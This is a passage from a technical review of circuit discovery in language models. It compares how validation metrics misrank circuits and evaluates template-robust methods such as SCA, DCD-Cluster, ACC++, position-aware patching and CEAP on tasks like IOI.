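Even when the validation and test scores used the same kind of ablation, the validation score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13–24% of pairs. With mean ablation, it ranked at most 54% of EAP-IG's pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Changing the metric made little difference. Under resample ablation, logit difference and probability difference misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

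Many of these misrankings probably come from noise in the test set. If one circuit disagrees with the model on two of the 100 test prompts and another disagrees on three, they differ by one percentage point, with a standard error of about two points. The average gaps for EAP-IG and ACDC under resample ablation are also only about one point, so a different set of 100 prompts might well reverse which circuit counts as better. The comparisons count gaps of any size.

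Noise in the test set can't explain all of the misranking, though. The test scores stay the same when the validation ablation changes, yet misranking becomes much more common under zero ablation for all four methods. Misranking also occurs among circuits made without any discovery method, by swapping parts of the reference circuits for other parts. On greater-than, validation scores under zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs of these circuits, and the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 points worse, a gap too large to be noise.

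The researchers' explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to components inside the circuit, and this affects some circuits less than others for reasons unrelated to how well they reproduce the model. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's normal activations on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made KL divergence rank the better circuit higher on both validation and test prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored activations may carry information that the circuit couldn't compute itself, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

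New wording can't explain the misranking, because the validation and test prompts are so similar. All the IOI prompts, for example, come from one ABBA template. The misranking would remain even if the prompts were perfectly representative, so it is a separate problem from template overfitting. A careful split reduces the chance of choosing a circuit by luck, but it can't correct a score that measures the wrong property.

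### How an overfitted circuit can still pass

The same person usually writes both the discovery templates and the held-out ones. None of the 15 IOI templates is in the passive voice or introduces a third person, so holding out some of them can't show whether the circuit works on such sentences. A researcher could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the original templates to write the held-out ones, but the colleague may still make similar choices, especially if the prompts have to align token by token with their counterfactuals.

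The model must also be able to do the task on the held-out prompts. If it barely prefers the right name, the denominator of normalised faithfulness is near zero, and the score means little. CircuitKIT can grade a dataset before discovery by checking, among other things, whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether its logit difference is large enough. This check avoids wasted effort, but it also removes prompts on which the model may work differently. A researcher who drops a template for this reason should say so and limit the claim to sentences the model handles well.

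A circuit that blends two mechanisms can pass even a leave-one-template-out test. Suppose GPT-2 small used one mechanism on seven of the IOI templates and another on the other eight. Whichever template the researcher leaves out, at least six that use its mechanism remain in the discovery set. If the circuit is large enough, it will contain both mechanisms and pass on all 15 templates, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did on two unrelated tasks. To detect the blend, the researcher would have to guess how to split the templates into two groups, then find a circuit on each group and test it on the other. For IOI in GPT-2 small, name order is a sensible first guess, because Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for individual prompts cluster by name order.

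## Can circuit discovery be made less dependent on the template?

Splitting IOI prompts by name order is a sensible guess for GPT-2 small only because researchers have already studied that model closely. For a new task or model, nobody knows in advance which prompts belong together, so several research groups have changed the discovery procedure. Some look for what differently worded prompts have in common, and others find a separate circuit for each group of prompts or for each prompt.

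### Averaging over paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA). It ranks whole attention heads and MLP weight matrices instead of edges. It relies on the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. Paraphrases of a prompt share the task but not the wording, so their gradients should agree on the weights that matter for the task. The method has four steps:

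1. Take 100 prompts, write five paraphrases of each, and average the five gradients.
2. Group the weights into an attention block and an MLP block for each layer. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions among the 100 averaged gradients. Keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length.
3. Give each head or matrix a share of its block, according to how much of the kept directions lies in its weights, adjusted for its size.
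4. Multiply that share by the block's consistency and rank by the result.

Consistency measures how far the prompts agree:

$$\text{consistency} = \left\| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{g}_i \right\|$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the averaged gradient for prompt $i$ in that block, scaled to length 1. The result is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and about 0.1 if there are 100 gradients pointing in random directions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it peaks near 0.6 in layers 6 to 8.

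Only step 1 deals with wording. If wording effects are independent across the five paraphrases, averaging reduces them to about 45% of their size (1/√5). Averaging does not reduce an effect that all five paraphrases share.

SCA doesn't need counterfactual prompts, which removes one choice that can change the circuit, but someone still has to choose a wrong answer for the IOI loss and supply the paraphrases. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had a language model draft paraphrase templates, then checked them by hand and with scripts. Each paraphrase had to end with the same word as the original and mention the key name or other entity as often as the original did. Every IOI paraphrase therefore ends in "to", which excludes the passive prompts that Rai and colleagues used.

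### Does SCA work on new paraphrases?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested SCA on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They patched the top-ranked heads and measured how quickly this closed the gap between the model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on most of the GPT-2 tasks. On three GPT-2 tasks, it needed about 20 to 40 heads to close 80% of the gap, while EAP-IG needed about 5 to 15. In Pythia, SCA did about as well as they did on six tasks. The two greater-than tasks in Pythia were uninformative because every method's scores were unstable, including those of a random ranking.

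For IOI, they also checked how highly each method ranked the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit among all 144 heads. They used average precision, which is 1 if all 26 come first and about 0.18 for a random order. SCA scored 0.694, and the EAP methods scored 0.86 to 0.89. SCA's top ten heads were all in the published circuit, but it tended to miss the induction and duplicate token heads.

None of these tests used paraphrases that SCA had not seen. The closest is a test of how many paraphrases SCA needs, which used a set of 15 for each IOI prompt. The averages below are over three runs.

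| Paraphrases per prompt | Average precision | Share of top ten heads in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.660 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.653 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.651 | 87% |

Extra paraphrases didn't improve the ranking and may have made it slightly worse, though the drop in average precision is within the variation between runs. The comparison is also a poor test of template dependence, because Wang and colleagues identified their 26 heads using template prompts. A method that didn't depend on the template might rank some of those heads lower and therefore score worse.

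A direct test would divide the 15 paraphrases into two sets, run SCA on each, and patch the resulting heads on the other set's prompts. Without such a test, the evidence that SCA gives stable circuits across wordings is indirect. The best evidence is a comparison across tasks, in which SCA found similar gradient directions for greater-than prompts about years and about prices, and for three datasets on subject-verb agreement, in both models.

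SCA may also look more stable because it ranks heads instead of edges. The ranking could stay the same while the connections between heads change, as those connections did on Nainani and colleagues' prompts.

The paraphrase gradients show how much wording matters. For IOI, the gradients of two paraphrases of the same prompt were 0.43 apart on average, compared with 0.77 between the averaged gradients of different prompts. For the simplest agreement task, the figures were 0.12 and 0.90. (Averaging shrinks the distances between prompts, so the ratios somewhat overstate the effect of wording.) Finding a circuit from a single template is therefore riskier for IOI than for simple subject-verb agreement.

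### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), which divides the prompts into groups and then runs an ordinary discovery method on each. The version they test, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
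3. Compress each list to 20 numbers, then use k-means clustering to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Run EAP-IG on each group to get one circuit per group.

Rai and colleagues first tried it on mixtures of different tasks, with about 600 prompts for discovery. In GPT-2, the mixture of IOI and sequence completion gave seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The sequence completion circuits scored well on their own task and near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. As a control, they split the same prompts at random into seven groups of the same sizes. The circuits from these random groups worked on both tasks, so each had blended the two.

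Variants of one task are harder to separate. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred to the other's prompts, all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by a single variant. In four of these pairs, different clusters' circuits also clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern of this kind. Random groups produced a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

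These results also depend on knowing how many clusters to look for. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues set the number with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random points would. On variants of one task, this rule split the prompts too finely, typically giving about ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. They therefore fixed the number of clusters at the number of variants, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know. The number of clusters also depends on the clustering algorithm. On a mixture of six IOI variants in Qwen, four versions of the method produced three, five, six and seven clusters.

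Prompts in separate clusters don't necessarily use separate mechanisms. In Llama, prompts that add two numbers and prompts that add three fell into entirely separate clusters. But the circuits found on each kind of prompt both score 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The two kinds of prompt probably differ in which edges get high scores but not in which edges the model needs. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

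They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. Without such a rule, a researcher with seven circuits doesn't know which one should explain an unfamiliar sentence. Testing all seven on the sentence and keeping the best score would make the set look better than it is, since more circuits give more chances of a good score.

### One circuit per prompt

ACC++, the tracing method of Franco and colleagues, avoids averaging across prompts altogether. It needs one ordinary run of the model on one prompt, with no counterfactual. It works from each head's attention score before normalisation. For a head at position $d$ attending to position $s$, the score is a sum over paired directions:

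$$A'_{ds} = \sum_{k} (x_d^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions that the head compares, and $\sigma_k$ is the weight on that comparison. Since each residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score is a sum of many contributions, each from one component along one direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions candidate signals.

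ACC++ starts tracing from the components that directly affect the right answer's logit. For each head among them, it removes candidate signals from the head's input, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to the chosen position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the components that sent them.

On IOI, the average circuit for a prompt has 85 nodes and 154 edges in GPT-2 small, and 87 nodes and 215 edges in Gemma-2 2B. An earlier version of the method gave 639 and 7,086 edges in those models. However, the stopping rule concerns attention, so a small ACC++ circuit doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's logit difference. Franco and colleagues did find that removing some of the signals from the model often affected its performance on IOI, even though it barely changed the residual stream.

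Tracing each prompt separately makes it possible to find families of prompts without choosing the groups in advance. These families differed between GPT-2 and Pythia, and DCD-Cluster shows similar variation in other models. When Rai and colleagues clustered ABBA, BABA and passive prompts, GPT-2's clusters roughly separated ABBA from BABA prompts. In Qwen and Llama, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a cluster, while the passive prompts mostly formed their own. A division of the IOI templates that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another.

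Explaining what distinguishes two families is harder. Franco and colleagues generated descriptions of signals automatically. These descriptions fitted the text that most strongly activated each signal better than they fitted random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Scoring edges by position

Most automated methods add up an edge's scores across all token positions before ranking it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two errors this causes. If an edge scores +5 at one name and −5 at another, its scores sum to zero and it drops out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

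They measured both errors for IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing the cancellation replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while changing the data sample replaced 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position, including the attention links between positions. On the greater-than task, with 500 prompts for discovery and 500 for testing, its circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

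Scoring by position would normally make discovery more dependent on templates, since every prompt would need the same length and layout. Haklay and colleagues relax this requirement with a schema, which divides prompts into labelled spans of words. For example, "war" in one greater-than prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject, even though "Black Plague" is one word longer. PEAP adds up the scores within each span and then averages over prompts. In two models and three tasks, circuits found this way had a better balance of size and faithfulness than position-blind circuits. The circuits were about as faithful when a language model wrote and applied the schema as when people wrote it.

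Schemas let wording and length vary within a dataset, but the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. A schema that labels the first name as the indirect object and the second as the subject fits ABBA prompts but not BABA prompts, so the two name orders need separate datasets and give separate circuits.

A schema that labels the subject's second mention could also allow S2 hacking, since the label tells the circuit which name to suppress.

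### Less noisy edge scores

Wu and colleagues' estimator, CEAP, reduces how much edge scores vary from sample to sample. In an invented example, an edge's activation moves by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 over five steps from the counterfactual to the clean input, and the gradients are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement by the average gradient, which gives 10 × 0.4 = 4. CEAP multiplies movement by gradient at each step and adds the results, which gives 4 × (1 × 0.5) + 6 × 0 = 2. Its score is lower because most of the movement happened where the metric no longer responded to it. This more sensible score makes the edge less likely to enter the circuit by accident.

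Better scores don't make a circuit found on one template apply to another, so Wu and colleagues advise running discovery separately for each template.

### Pooling or splitting

SCA pools differently worded prompts to find what they share, while DCD and ACC++ split them, and Wu and colleagues also advise splitting. Pooling gives one circuit that is claimed to apply broadly, with each edge score based on many prompts, but it may blend different mechanisms, as happened in Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits. Splitting avoids some of this blending, but each circuit covers fewer sentences and is based on less data.

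Splitting the prompts can seriously reduce the data available for each group. DCD-Cluster divided about 600 discovery prompts for Llama into 11 clusters, or about 55 prompts each. In the earlier example of 30,000 edges with no true effect, about 780 false edges would pass with 55 prompts and practically none with 600. Splitting therefore makes more sense with a low-noise estimator such as CEAP, or with templates that can generate new prompts for each group.

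The appendix scores from Rai and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison for name order, because every discovery set had 600 prompts and the sets differed only in whether they contained one order or both.

| Model | Test prompts | Circuit from the same order | Circuit from the other order | Pooled circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 small | BABA | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
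| Qwen | ABBA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Qwen | BABA | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama | ABBA | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Llama | BABA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In GPT-2, the pooled circuit does worse than each order's own circuit, and on ABBA prompts it also does worse than the circuit from BABA prompts. Noisy gradients don't explain this, because the pooled circuit still did worse when Rai and colleagues scored edges by direct ablation. On ABBA prompts, the circuits from ABBA, BABA and pooled prompts then scored 0.87, 0.93 and 0.57. Pooling therefore lost something that both single-order circuits had. One possible cause is cancellation, where an edge that helps in one order and hurts in the other gets an average score near zero.

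Pooling does little harm in Qwen, where all the circuits score within about 0.14 of the model. In Llama, the BABA circuit is nearly perfect on both orders, and it does better on ABBA prompts than either the pooled circuit or the ABBA circuit. The size of the problem depends on the model, as do the families in Franco and colleagues' study.

Other results support using varied prompts for discovery. Wu and Barez got better circuits for an IOI prompt from its paraphrases than from the prompt itself, and Rai and colleagues' circuits from three-person prompts worked far better on two-person prompts than two-person circuits did on three-person prompts. The added variety seems to have exposed edges that the model needs more generally. Combining prompts is risky when the model handles them differently, and running discovery on the pooled set doesn't reveal whether it does.

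A researcher could instead find a separate circuit for each group of prompts and merge groups only after testing their circuits on each other's prompts. With one group per IOI template, this would take 15 discovery runs and 210 transfer tests (15 × 14). Groups whose circuits transfer in both directions could then share a discovery set. This rule would probably merge the two name orders in Qwen but keep them apart in GPT-2, where the ABBA circuit performs poorly on BABA prompts.

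Researchers would still need to test the merged groups on a template that wasn't used to form them. DCD-Cluster hasn't been tested this way, since its test prompts come from the same variants as its discovery prompts. If a new template fits none of the existing groups, the researcher has found another family, and the claim has to exclude that kind of sentence until someone finds its circuit.
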